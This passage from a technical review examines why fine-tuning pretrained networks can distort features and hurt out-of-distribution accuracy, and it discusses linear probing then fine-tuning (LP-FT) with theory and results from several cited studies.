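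Unchanged features in unseen directions therefore do no harm by themselves. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, had already used the fact that first-layer gradients stay in the training span, but their networks kept the last layer from pretraining. They found that fine-tuning such a network corrects its predictions inside the span and only rescales the rest of the original predictor. If the new task's weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, this rescaling is exactly right in the limit of infinite depth but only partly right with two layers. The row with a starting head of 1 is an example of the two-layer case, with an unseen prediction of 0.80.

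A head therefore doesn't have to be random to cause distortion. CLIP's text-derived head could also have caused it, since probing produced a considerably better head on ImageNet.

The head's learning rate relative to the features' also matters. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves the one-feature network exactly for layers with different learning rates. The conserved quantity is then η_B v² − η_v‖B‖², where η_B and η_v are the learning rates of the features and the head. If the head in the example starts at 0 but has ten times the learning rate of the features, the unseen prediction ends at 0.87 instead of 0.62.

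### The lower bound on OOD error

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends the example to any number of features and training inputs. At every time t during fine-tuning,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs. The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over those inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is their mean squared component in the direction where it is smallest. If σ_min(Σ) is zero, OOD inputs have no component in some direction, and the bound as written becomes trivial. Kumar and colleagues note that the argument requires only that there be more than k OOD directions outside S.

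The head alignment error φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal one:

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.

For a head that starts at zero, φ equals ‖v⋆‖². Choosing a better scale for random initialization doesn't solve the problem, because a random head rarely has both the right direction and the right size. If the entries of v₀ are Gaussian with any variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ, φ² is at least a constant times δ(v⋆ᵀv⋆)². However, φ = 0 does not guarantee success, because squaring removes the sign. In the example, a starting head of −√2 has φ = 0 and still produces the worst result in the table.

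R₀, the space spanned by the rows of B₀, contains the input directions that the pretrained features respond to. S⊥ contains every direction orthogonal to S, the span of the training inputs. The largest principal angle between R₀ and S⊥, θ_max, measures how badly they align. Its cosine is the length of the shortest projection onto S⊥ of any unit vector in R₀, which is 0.71 in the example. If B₀ lay exactly along the training direction, the cosine would be zero, and fine-tuning would only rescale the features, which the head can compensate for. If S is randomly oriented, the cosine is positive with probability 1.

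Kumar and colleagues subtract the feature error ε, although worse features would be expected to increase OOD error. They do so because the errors in the pretrained features and the changes made by fine-tuning could cancel, though they think this is unlikely. The theorem is therefore informative only when the pretrained features are good. At ε = 0, it shows that fine-tuning always has some OOD error, while probing has none.

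The bound is better evidence that an error exists than of how large it is. For the two-dimensional example, with Σ equal to the identity matrix, the formula gives 0.24, while the actual root error is 0.38. (The example lies at the edge of the theorem's stated dimensions, but the proof still works there.) With d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100, a randomly oriented S has a cosine of roughly 0.6. If ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and the head starts at zero, the bound on the root error is about 0.015, or 0.0002 after squaring, whereas a model that always predicted zero would have a squared error of 1. These figures are only rough because the proof drops constant factors. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest principal angle could replace the largest, which would prove an error in every direction outside the training span, not just some.

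### The conserved quantity behind the proof

The proof relies on a general version of the constant v² − b₁². Under gradient flow, dv/dt = −2Bq and dB/dt = −2vqᵀ. The matrices vvᵀ and BBᵀ then both change at the rate −2(Bqvᵀ + vqᵀBᵀ), so

vvᵀ − BBᵀ

stays constant. If the head changes, the features have to change with it. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this balancedness property for any two consecutive linear layers.

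The argument is simplest when the pretrained features are perfect, so B₀ = B⋆. Suppose the fine-tuned model is right on every input at some time t, so B_tᵀv_t = w⋆. Fine-tuning does not change the features in directions outside S, and the principal-angle condition ensures that these directions produce every possible feature vector. The head must therefore equal v⋆ for the model to be right on all of them.

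Now multiply the conserved matrix by v⋆ᵀ on the left and v⋆ on the right. Its value at the start must equal its value at time t:

(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖² = (v_tᵀv⋆)² − ‖B_tᵀv⋆‖².

If v_t = v⋆, then B_tᵀv⋆ and B₀ᵀv⋆ both equal w⋆, so the two norms cancel, leaving (v₀ᵀv⋆)² = (v⋆ᵀv⋆)². This means φ = 0, so a model that starts with φ > 0 can never be right everywhere. The full proof assumes the model is only nearly right, and the resulting errors produce the other terms in the bound.

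In the two-dimensional example, a model that starts from v = 0 cannot be right on both (0, 1) and the training input. The head would have to reach √2 for the prediction on (0, 1) to be correct. The conserved difference would then require b₁ = 1.58, and the prediction for the training input would be 2.24 instead of 1.

Early stopping doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on training having finished. In the example, the prediction for (0, 1) rises steadily from 0 to 0.62, so every earlier checkpoint is worse than the final one. Even choosing the checkpoint using OOD labels would not match probing. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness peaks partway through fine-tuning, but this doesn't conflict with the argument because OOD accuracy was still rising after the peak.

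### Probing compared with full fine-tuning

To compare the two methods, Kumar and colleagues assume that all ID inputs, not only the training inputs, lie in S, that there are at least m training examples, and that m is greater than k. Under these assumptions, the ratio of probing's OOD error to the lowest OOD error reached during fine-tuning goes to zero in probability as B₀ approaches B⋆ (Theorem 3.5). The square root of probing's OOD error is at most proportional to ε, so it vanishes as the features improve, while fine-tuning's error stays above a positive constant (Theorem 3.3).

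Probing requires training inputs that activate every pretrained feature. If the one training input in the example were (1, −1), its feature would be zero and probing could learn nothing about the head. The theorem excludes this case by requiring cos θ_max(R⋆, S) > 0, where R⋆ is the row space of B⋆.

For Gaussian training inputs, Kumar and colleagues also say how good the features have to be. With probability at least 1 − δ, probing beats every checkpoint of fine-tuning if ε is below a constant times

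cos θ_max(R⋆, S⊥) · cos² θ_max(R⋆, S) · δ² / (√k · log(n/δ)),

where n is the number of training examples. The threshold falls as the number of features grows. Above it the theorem makes no prediction, and with poor features fine-tuning can be the better method OOD as well.

Fine-tuning has lower ID error than probing when the features are imperfect. This holds with probability 1 if w⋆ lies outside R₀, the angles meet a similar condition, and training converges to a local minimum (Proposition 3.6). Every local minimum of this loss is also a global one, so fine-tuning reaches zero training error. Since the training inputs span S, it also predicts all ID inputs correctly. Probing can adjust only k numbers, which are generally too few to fit m > k independent directions when the features are slightly wrong.

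A three-dimensional example shows both sides of the tradeoff. Let w⋆ = (1, 1, 1), and let a single pretrained feature point along (1, 0.8, 1), which is slightly wrong in the second coordinate. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1.

| Method | (1, 0, 0), seen | (0, 1, 0), seen | (0, 0, 1), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| FT from v = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
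| LP-FT | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |

Probing gives slightly wrong predictions on every input. Fine-tuning from zero gives exact predictions on the training inputs, but its prediction on the unseen input is a third too low. When fine-tuning starts from the probed head, it corrects the feature in the two seen directions, and the head only changes from 1.783 to 1.785. The prediction on the unseen input therefore stays almost the same as it was after probing.

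### Fine-tuning from the probed head

The three-dimensional example illustrates the reasoning behind LP-FT, but the proven result is much narrower. Proposition 3.7 covers only perfect features, for which probing finds the ideal head. The error on every training input is then zero, and so are the gradients for the head and the features. The fine-tuning stage therefore changes nothing, and LP-FT has the same zero OOD error as probing alone. In slides on the paper, Kumar and colleagues call this analysis "very toy". For imperfect features, they proved a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning from a badly aligned head but found no upper bound on the error of LP-FT.

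According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), features in an overparameterized two-layer linear network move less during fine-tuning if the head is trained for longer first. This result does not cover OOD error. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion* (2024) shows that when training adds noise to protect the privacy of individual examples, LP-FT can beat probing alone even with highly effective features.

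The case for LP-FT is weaker when pretraining has missed a feature that the new task needs. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) gave a small nonlinear network all but one of the features it needed. Even with unlimited data, probing gives the known features the wrong weights, because those weights also compensate for the missing feature. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, the head has to change again, and the known features change with it.

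In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, the network had 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well for the first epochs, but then its test error rose. To measure the damage to the known features, they refitted the head to the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error. By this measure, LP-FT ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning, so probing first had only delayed it. When the head learned much faster than the features throughout training, there was almost no distortion and the network still learned the missing feature. They proved a version of this result for the limit in which the head adapts instantly, the missing feature's neuron starts vanishingly small and the true features are at right angles to each other. The number of examples needed is then proportional to the input dimension and doesn't grow with the number of known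 features.

The test inputs in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the 4,000 random examples span all 500 dimensions. The experiment therefore measures whether features survive fine-tuning, not accuracy under distribution shift. The result also means that a nonlinear network can lose pretrained features in a setting where the linear theory predicts no lasting harm.

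### How far the linear theory reaches

Requiring OOD inputs to leave the training span is a strong condition. In the linear network, a shift that only changes how often each direction inside S appears does no harm, because fine-tuning is exact throughout S. But the theorem doesn't need a distribution shift. If there are too few training examples to span the ID inputs, the same bound applies to ID error. Kumar and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that probing can outperform fine-tuning when examples are very scarce, while fine-tuning was better on all 11 of their datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

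The meaning of the span is also unclear for real images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and ImageNet has over a million training images, which is more than enough to span that space. Taken literally, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, since no sketch lies outside the span of the photographs. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a network as a linear function of its weights. The relevant dimension is then the number of weights, which is usually far larger than the number of training examples. They leave that extension to future work.

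The proof doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. For two layers separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, Du and colleagues could prove only that, for each neuron, the squared size of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights stays constant during training. This is much weaker than the matrix version that the proof uses. In a nonlinear feature extractor, photographs and sketches pass through the same lower layers, so training on photographs changes the features of sketches too. The theory also assumes squared loss and noise-free numerical labels, but the benchmarks are classification tasks.

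## Linear probing before fine-tuning, tested on ten shifts

LP-FT gives fine-tuning a head that already suits the pretrained features, so training has less reason to change them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every training example through the frozen feature extractor and store the features.
2. Fit the head to the stored features by logistic regression, with an L2 penalty whose strength gives the best accuracy on held-out ID data.
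3. Copy this head into the network and train all the weights together, usually at a smaller learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning uses.
4. Choose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out ID data.

No step uses OOD data. Probing takes little compute, so the whole procedure takes about as much as full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier uses of the procedure in a 2016 robotics paper by Levine and colleagues and in a tutorial from fastai, a deep-learning course, but say that nobody had used it to improve accuracy under distribution shift. Newer methods build on it. For example, *FACT* (2026) uses probing as the first of its three training phases.

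### Accuracy on the ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared FT, LP and LP-FT on six fine-tuning datasets with ten OOD test sets. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50s for the rest, each with pretraining suited to the task, such as on unlabelled satellite images for FMoW. They ran each setting once on ImageNet and three times on the other datasets.

Average ID accuracy was 85.1% for FT, 82.9% for LP and 85.7% for LP-FT. Average OOD accuracy was 59.3%, 66.2% and 68.9%, respectively. LP was about two points less accurate than FT on ID data but about seven points more accurate OOD, and LP-FT had the best average on both. The OOD gap between LP and FT varied widely across the ten shifts.

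| OOD test set | FT (%) | LP (%) | Lead of LP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

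LP's total lead across the ten shifts is 69 points, and about 60 of those come from the first three rows. On the other seven, LP leads by about one point on average. The ten shifts are also not ten independent experiments, because all four ImageNet rows come from the same fine-tuned model.

DomainNet is unusual because FT did worse than LP there on ID data too, with 84.5% against 89.4%, so FT's poor OOD accuracy did not come from fitting the training distribution better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 sketches was too small. Without DomainNet, LP's average lead over FT under shift falls from seven points to five. LP-FT's small ID advantage over FT also becomes a deficit of 0.7 points, mostly because of FMoW, where LP-FT got 51.8% and FT 56.5%.

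LP-FT beat FT on every OOD test set. Its average lead over LP was smaller, at 2.7 points, and more than half of that came from the two CIFAR-10 shifts, where LP-FT reached 90.7% on STL and 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1. LP had fitted even the ID data relatively poorly on CIFAR-10. On Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, LP-FT and LP were within about a point of each other. The second stage raised ID accuracy there with little or no loss of OOD accuracy.

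On Living-17 with CLIP pretraining, LP was slightly more accurate than LP-FT on OOD data. LP-FT recovered 86% of the OOD gap between FT and LP with a ResNet-50 and 75% with a vision transformer, and it was the most accurate method on ID data with both models.

Higher ID accuracy doesn't fully explain LP-FT's advantage over FT. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints that both had 97.2% ID accuracy, LP-FT got 90.2% on STL and FT got 81.8%. LP-FT therefore has higher effective robustness than FT on this shift, regardless of the baseline.

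The ImageNet comparison is less controlled. FT trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, while LP and LP-FT used plain ones. This probably didn't hurt FT, which got worse on both ID and OOD data without the augmentation. The learning rates are a more serious difference, since the three candidates for LP-FT's second stage were each a tenth of the corresponding rate for FT. Kumar and colleagues report that the comparison was not very sensitive to the learning rate. But in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a gentler optimizer setting removed most of the damage, so FT at LP-FT's smaller rates would have been a useful control.

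### Early stopping and feature movement

In the linear theory, no checkpoint of fine-tuning matches linear probing on OOD inputs when the pretrained features are good. To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues used OOD accuracy to choose fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point, as well as linear probing's penalty, which isn't possible in practice. Fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, and it did not improve on any of the four ImageNet shifts.

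FMoW was an exception, where FT rose from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook LP, which got 37.1%. Selecting the model on ID data had caused much of FT's apparent weakness on that dataset. LP's lead on STL also shrank to about half a point. The prediction therefore held clearly only where the original gap was large.

The theory also predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of in-distribution inputs more than those of out-of-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each held-out image's features before and after fine-tuning.

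| Fine-tuning data | FT, ID | FT, OOD | LP-FT, ID | LP-FT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 0.0057 | 0.0054 |

On Living-17, OOD features moved 89% as far as ID features under FT. The difference is well outside the measurement error, but it is weak evidence for distortion. In the linear network, features don't change in directions outside the training span, whereas here the OOD features moved nearly as far as the ID features. An average distance also doesn't measure direction. If the features of all images had shifted in the same way, a new head could compensate, however large the shift. If the ID images had features about 13% longer than the OOD images, a uniform rescaling would produce the same difference.

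On FMoW, fine-tuning moved OOD features more than ID features, yet linear probing beat fine-tuning on OOD accuracy by about the same margin as on Living-17. So even within this set of experiments, the difference between ID and OOD feature movement doesn't predict the loss of OOD accuracy.

The reversed pattern is stronger in a network that predicts the properties of molecules. In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that had learned to predict energies and forces between atoms. Their OOD test molecules had unusually high or low values of the property being predicted. For one electronic property, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the distribution of features, using the Wasserstein distance. It was 3.75 for ID molecules and 6.54 for OOD molecules. Across eight properties, fine-tuning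 still had the expected weakness under shift, improving on training from scratch by 17.8% on ID data but only 5.6% on OOD data. Zhang and colleagues interpret the larger OOD change as overfitting. A deep network can evidently lose robustness while its OOD features change more than its ID features, which is the opposite of what happens in the linear model.

The drop in total movement under LP-FT is much better evidence that the starting head matters. Features moved less under LP-FT than under FT by a factor of about 9 on FMoW, 20 on Living-17, 100 on Entity-30 and 1,000 on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, ID features moved 0.0223 under FT and 0.0007 under LP-FT, although ID accuracy was almost the same, at 97.3% and 97.5%. Nearly all of the movement under FT was therefore unnecessary for learning the task.

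Part of the reduction may come from the smaller learning rates that suit LP-FT. The result also fits any explanation in which robustness falls as features move away from their pretrained values, whether or not they move unevenly. A large change in one part of a network also doesn't prove that this part caused the loss of robustness. Hwang and colleagues found one layer that changed unusually strongly in the web-pretrained models that lost the most robustness. When they froze it during fine-tuning, the average robustness loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

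### A faster head, a penalty and a side network

If the problem is that features change while the head is still poor, there are other ways to limit that change. Kumar and colleagues tried three on Living-17. They gave the head ten times the learning rate of the other layers so that it would learn faster, used an L2-SP penalty to discourage changes to the feature extractor, and tried side-tuning, which trains a second network and adds its features to the frozen pretrained ones.

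| Method on Living-17 | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| FT with an L2-SP penalty | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| FT with a faster head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| LP | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

The penalty and the faster head each closed about half of the OOD gap between FT and LP without lowering ID accuracy, as one would expect if feature changes cause the gap. Side-tuning came closer to LP under shift but had the lowest ID accuracy in the table. Kumar and colleagues think this is because its second network starts from random weights and trains on only about 40,000 images.

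LP-FT did best, even though its search covered only six combinations of settings and the penalty's covered 30. However, the penalty's strength was chosen by ID accuracy, which tends to select a weak penalty, and only one learning-rate ratio was tried for the head. The ranking also comes from a single dataset, and in Boursier and Flammarion's simulation, a higher learning rate for the head did better than LP-FT.

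### Later tests of LP-FT

Later studies report more mixed results. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested LP-FT on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17, using both the full training sets and subsets of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images. Their reference model was a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. In the small-data runs, they trained only a classifier on its frozen features, so the comparison shows whether fine-tuning after probing improves on probing alone.

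With the full training sets, LP-FT changed the reference model's OOD accuracy by −0.6 points on ImageNet, −0.2 on iWildCam and +7.5 on Camelyon17. On the ImageNet subset with about 13 images per class, LP-FT was the only method tested that failed to improve robustness. On Camelyon17, the gain disappeared with 15,000 training images for both CLIP and the reference model. OOD accuracies on Camelyon17 vary widely, so neither the gain nor its disappearance is very firm evidence. Singh and colleagues conclude that a method that works with plenty of data may not work with little.

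*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) likewise reports that training all the weights of a vision transformer on limited data often lowers accuracy notably, even after probing.

LP-FT also helps less when the frozen features fit the task poorly. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight fine-tuning methods on molecular data, with test molecules that differed from the training set in core structure or size. Linear probing was the worst method under both shifts for Mole-BERT, one of the models tested, which was pretrained on unlabelled molecules. The scores below are AUCs averaged over eight classification tasks, where random guessing gets 50.

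| Mole-BERT, average AUC | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New core structures | 73.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Different sizes | 71.8 | 69.0 | 71.8 |

With only 50 or 100 labelled molecules, linear probing before fine-tuning (LP-FT) did not help models pretrained without labels and ranked among the worst methods. Liu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting and a bias towards the few examples available.

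Theoretical support for LP-FT has grown only slightly. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) considers clients that train a shared model without pooling their data and then each adapt it to their own data. It proves that the loss across all clients is no higher after LP-FT than after FT. But the proof assumes perfect features, as the original result on LP-FT did.

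Hwang and colleagues tested networks that already had a trained ImageNet head, so a random head could not have caused their loss of robustness. LP-FT preserved robustness better than FT in 14 of 15 networks, but never by more than three points. The LAION-2B network lost 38.1 points with FT and 37.1 with LP-FT, but only 2.0 with LP alone.

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) found that LP-FT could even do harm. They trained PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. They then tested it on nine OOD datasets with changes to the images, questions or answers.

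| PaliGemma-3B | ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| LP | 78.2 | 55.0 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| Fine-tuning without probing | 86.3 | 62.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on all nine OOD datasets, so there was no loss of robustness for LP-FT to prevent. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning was robust because it kept the structure and loss function of pretraining, whereas an image classifier usually gets a new head and a new loss. This would explain why probing first did not help, but not why it lowered the score by three points.

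## Competing explanations of why probing first helps

According to the distortion theory, LP-FT works because probing finds a head close to the best one for the pretrained features, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change them much. But a probed head differs from a random one in several ways. Its predictions on the training data are more accurate, its weights are usually much larger, and it relies on some features more than others. Researchers also tend to use a smaller learning rate after probing. Any of these could explain why the features change less, and the explanation matters in practice because probing would be unnecessary if only the learning rate mattered.

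The formula for a single training step shows where each of these differences comes in. Let g(x) be the features of an input x, and let V be the head, now written as a matrix with one row per class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, show that one step of gradient descent on this loss changes the features of x by approximately

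Δg(x) = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate divided by the number of training examples. The error on training example xᵢ is δᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ, where pᵢ contains the predicted probabilities and yᵢ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by Vᵀ turns the error into a direction in feature space. The matrix K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly an update that moves the features of xᵢ also moves those of x. In the linear network, it is xᵀxᵢ times the identity matrix, so it is zero when x is orthogonal to the training inputs. Probing changes V and δᵢ, but it leaves K unchanged because the feature extractor stays frozen.

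### The error when fine-tuning starts

Ren and colleagues focus on δᵢ. They call its average length at the start of fine-tuning the initial energy, and they show that the features move, on average, at most a constant times this energy. The bound is loose and assumes that K changes slowly. It suggests that how long the probe is trained controls how much the features change, since longer training usually leaves less error.

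The perfect features in Kumar and colleagues' analysis are the limiting case, in which probing leaves no error. Ren and colleagues think this case is rare in practice, because with cross-entropy the predicted probability of the correct class never quite reaches 1, and a probe's training accuracy is often far below 100%. They also expect most pretrained features to need some adaptation, in which case the best probe stops before it converges.

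To test this, they probed for between 0 and 200 epochs before fine-tuning and chose the number of epochs that gave the highest validation accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for four of their ten combinations of pretraining and new task.

| Pretraining data | New task | No probing (%) | 200 epochs (%) | Best number of epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without labels | Flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
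| ImageNet, with labels | STL | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet, with labels | CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | Flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |

The tuned probe did best in all ten combinations, but in seven of them it was less than one point ahead of the better extreme. Tuning also gave it an advantage, because both extremes were among the options. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment does not show whether stopping early helps under distribution shift.

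Initial error does not easily explain the last row. After 200 epochs of probing, the head still classified only 7% of the training flowers correctly, so most of the error remained. Yet fine-tuning from this head ended 17 points lower than fine-tuning from a random head, so the long probe must have done harm in some other way.

Ren and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the probe's error from its accuracy, using STL and an ImageNet-pretrained network. They trained the head with label smoothing, which replaces each label with a mixture, here 90% the correct class and 10% spread evenly over all classes. A head trained this way makes less confident predictions, so it can classify every training image correctly and still have some error when fine-tuning switches to the ordinary labels. The probe reached 100% training accuracy in every case.

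| Smoothed labels used in | Squared feature movement | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 6.7 | 97.6 |
| Probing only | 9.3 | 97.9 |
| Both stages | 7.4 | 97.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 13.9 | 97.0 |

Smoothing the labels only in the probe made the features move further, as the account predicts, and using the same labels in both stages removed most of the difference. Smoothing them only during fine-tuning reverses the sign of the remaining error, because the model has to become less confident. The features moved furthest in that run, and accuracy fell. The differences in accuracy are small, but they suggest that the direction in which features move matters as well as the distance.

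A small head-swapping experiment on handwritten digits supports the same explanation. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of a network after probes of different lengths, then tested every head with every feature extractor. After a moderate or long probe, the heads were largely interchangeable. After little or no probing, the feature extractor no longer worked well with heads from the other runs. A random head changes direction rapidly at the start of training, so the early updates push the features in inconsistent directions.

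### The size of the head

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive the same formula for feature change but draw attention to V. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ(x, xᵢ), which measures how much a training step on xᵢ changes the model's output for x. For a network with a linear head, it is the sum of two parts:

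Θ(x, xᵢ) = (g(x)ᵀg(xᵢ) + 1) I + V K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ.

The part with the identity matrix I comes from updating the head. It depends only on the features, so probing doesn't change it. The other part comes from updating the feature extractor, and the head appears in it twice, compared with once in the formula for Δg(x).

Suppose a head becomes 26 times larger without changing direction. For the same error and learning rate, a training step then moves the features 26 times as far but changes the outputs about 680 times as much. The features therefore need to move only 1/26 as far to produce a given change in the outputs. A larger head reduces the total feature movement, even though each step at the same learning rate is larger, because fewer or smaller steps are enough to fit the labels.

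Probing does make the head this much larger. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on CommitmentBank (CB), where the task is to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The norm of the head, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, rose from 0.95 to 24.8 during probing. Full fine-tuning from a random head left it at 0.96. Another set of runs in the same paper gives 33.5 after probing. The head grows because larger weights make correct predictions more confident, which further reduces the cross-entropy loss. In full fine-tuning the features can also change to separate the classes, but in probing only the head can change.

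Tomihari and Sato tested the effect of weight size directly by multiplying the head's weights by factors between 0.1 and 100 just before fine-tuning. Larger weights almost always led to less feature change, whether the head was randomly initialized or trained by probing.

For a probed head, this test does not separate size from initial error, because enlarging the head makes its correct predictions more confident, which also reduces the error. The random heads are better evidence. Enlarging a random head makes it confidently wrong on many examples, which tends to raise the initial error, yet the features moved less. If the error alone controlled feature change, one would expect them to move more. Size isn't the whole explanation either, because LP-FT still generally moved the features less than FT when both started from large heads. CB was the exception, perhaps because it has only 225 training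 examples.

The linear distortion theory makes a different prediction about the size of the starting head. In its two-dimensional example, a head larger than the probed one also distorted the features. But that example uses squared loss, which penalizes outputs that are too large. In classification, multiplying all outputs by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest, so an oversized head can still be a good starting point.

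Smaller feature changes did not improve robustness by a comparable amount. Tomihari and Sato trained models on Amazon reviews and tested them on three other sentiment datasets. The table gives averages over those three.

| Method | OOD accuracy (%) | Feature change on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 49.8 | 0 |
| FT | 56.4 | 17.7 |
| LP-FT | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| LoRA | 58.3 | 7.7 |
| LoRA after probing | 54.8 | 2.2 |

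LP-FT moved the features about one-eighth as far as FT did but gained only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. LoRA had the best average even though it moved the features more than three times as far as LP-FT did. With LoRA, probing first reduced feature change but lowered OOD accuracy. Head size therefore explains LP-FT's smaller feature change much better than it explains accuracy under shift.

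Large heads also tend to make models overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 18.9 points after LP-FT and 13.6 after FT. Temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced these gaps to 2.4 and 1.8 points, but it hardly helped on CB. Dividing the outputs has the same effect as shrinking the head after training and does not change the predicted classes.

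### Reliance on the easiest features

Even if probing keeps the features intact, the head may rely on the wrong ones. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested this with images that pair a CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit. The picture determines the label, but in training each class usually appears with its own digit, which is easier to learn. For the OOD test, they replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with ones from STL and paired them with random digits.

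| How often the digit matches the class in training | LP (%) | FT (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

FT relied heavily on the digit, and probing first prevented most of this. But preserving the features did not remove the reliance entirely. In the last row, the linear probe scored 95.1% when the digits in the STL test matched the classes as they had in training, 18 points more than with random digits. Its feature extractor was frozen, so feature distortion cannot have caused the difference. Distortion was also not always harmful here, since LP-FT beat LP by five points when the digit matched the class 95% of the time.

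The formula for Δg(x) shows how a bad probe can affect fine-tuning. The error reaches the features only through Vᵀ, so if the head gives a useful feature no weight, the first update does not improve that feature. Fine-tuning then tends to strengthen the features that the probe already uses.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the probing stage in three ways, all meant to make the head use more than the easiest feature:

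- Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to the features that alters the head's predictions most, and trains the head to resist it.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation changes the features in whatever direction makes the head least certain, then trains on the changed features.
- A soup of probes averages the weights of several heads, each of which can use only some of the features.

On the digit-and-picture data, each variant raised LP-FT's accuracy with random digits by at least two points. Using the first two techniques during fine-tuning instead of probing worked less well, with a loss of up to four points for uncertainty-driven perturbation. This fits the idea that the probe determines which features fine-tuning develops.

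Models with equally preserved features but different accuracy under shift can help distinguish this account from feature distortion. Trivedi and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10. They compared the features before and after training using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of features differ only by a rotation and a uniform rescaling.

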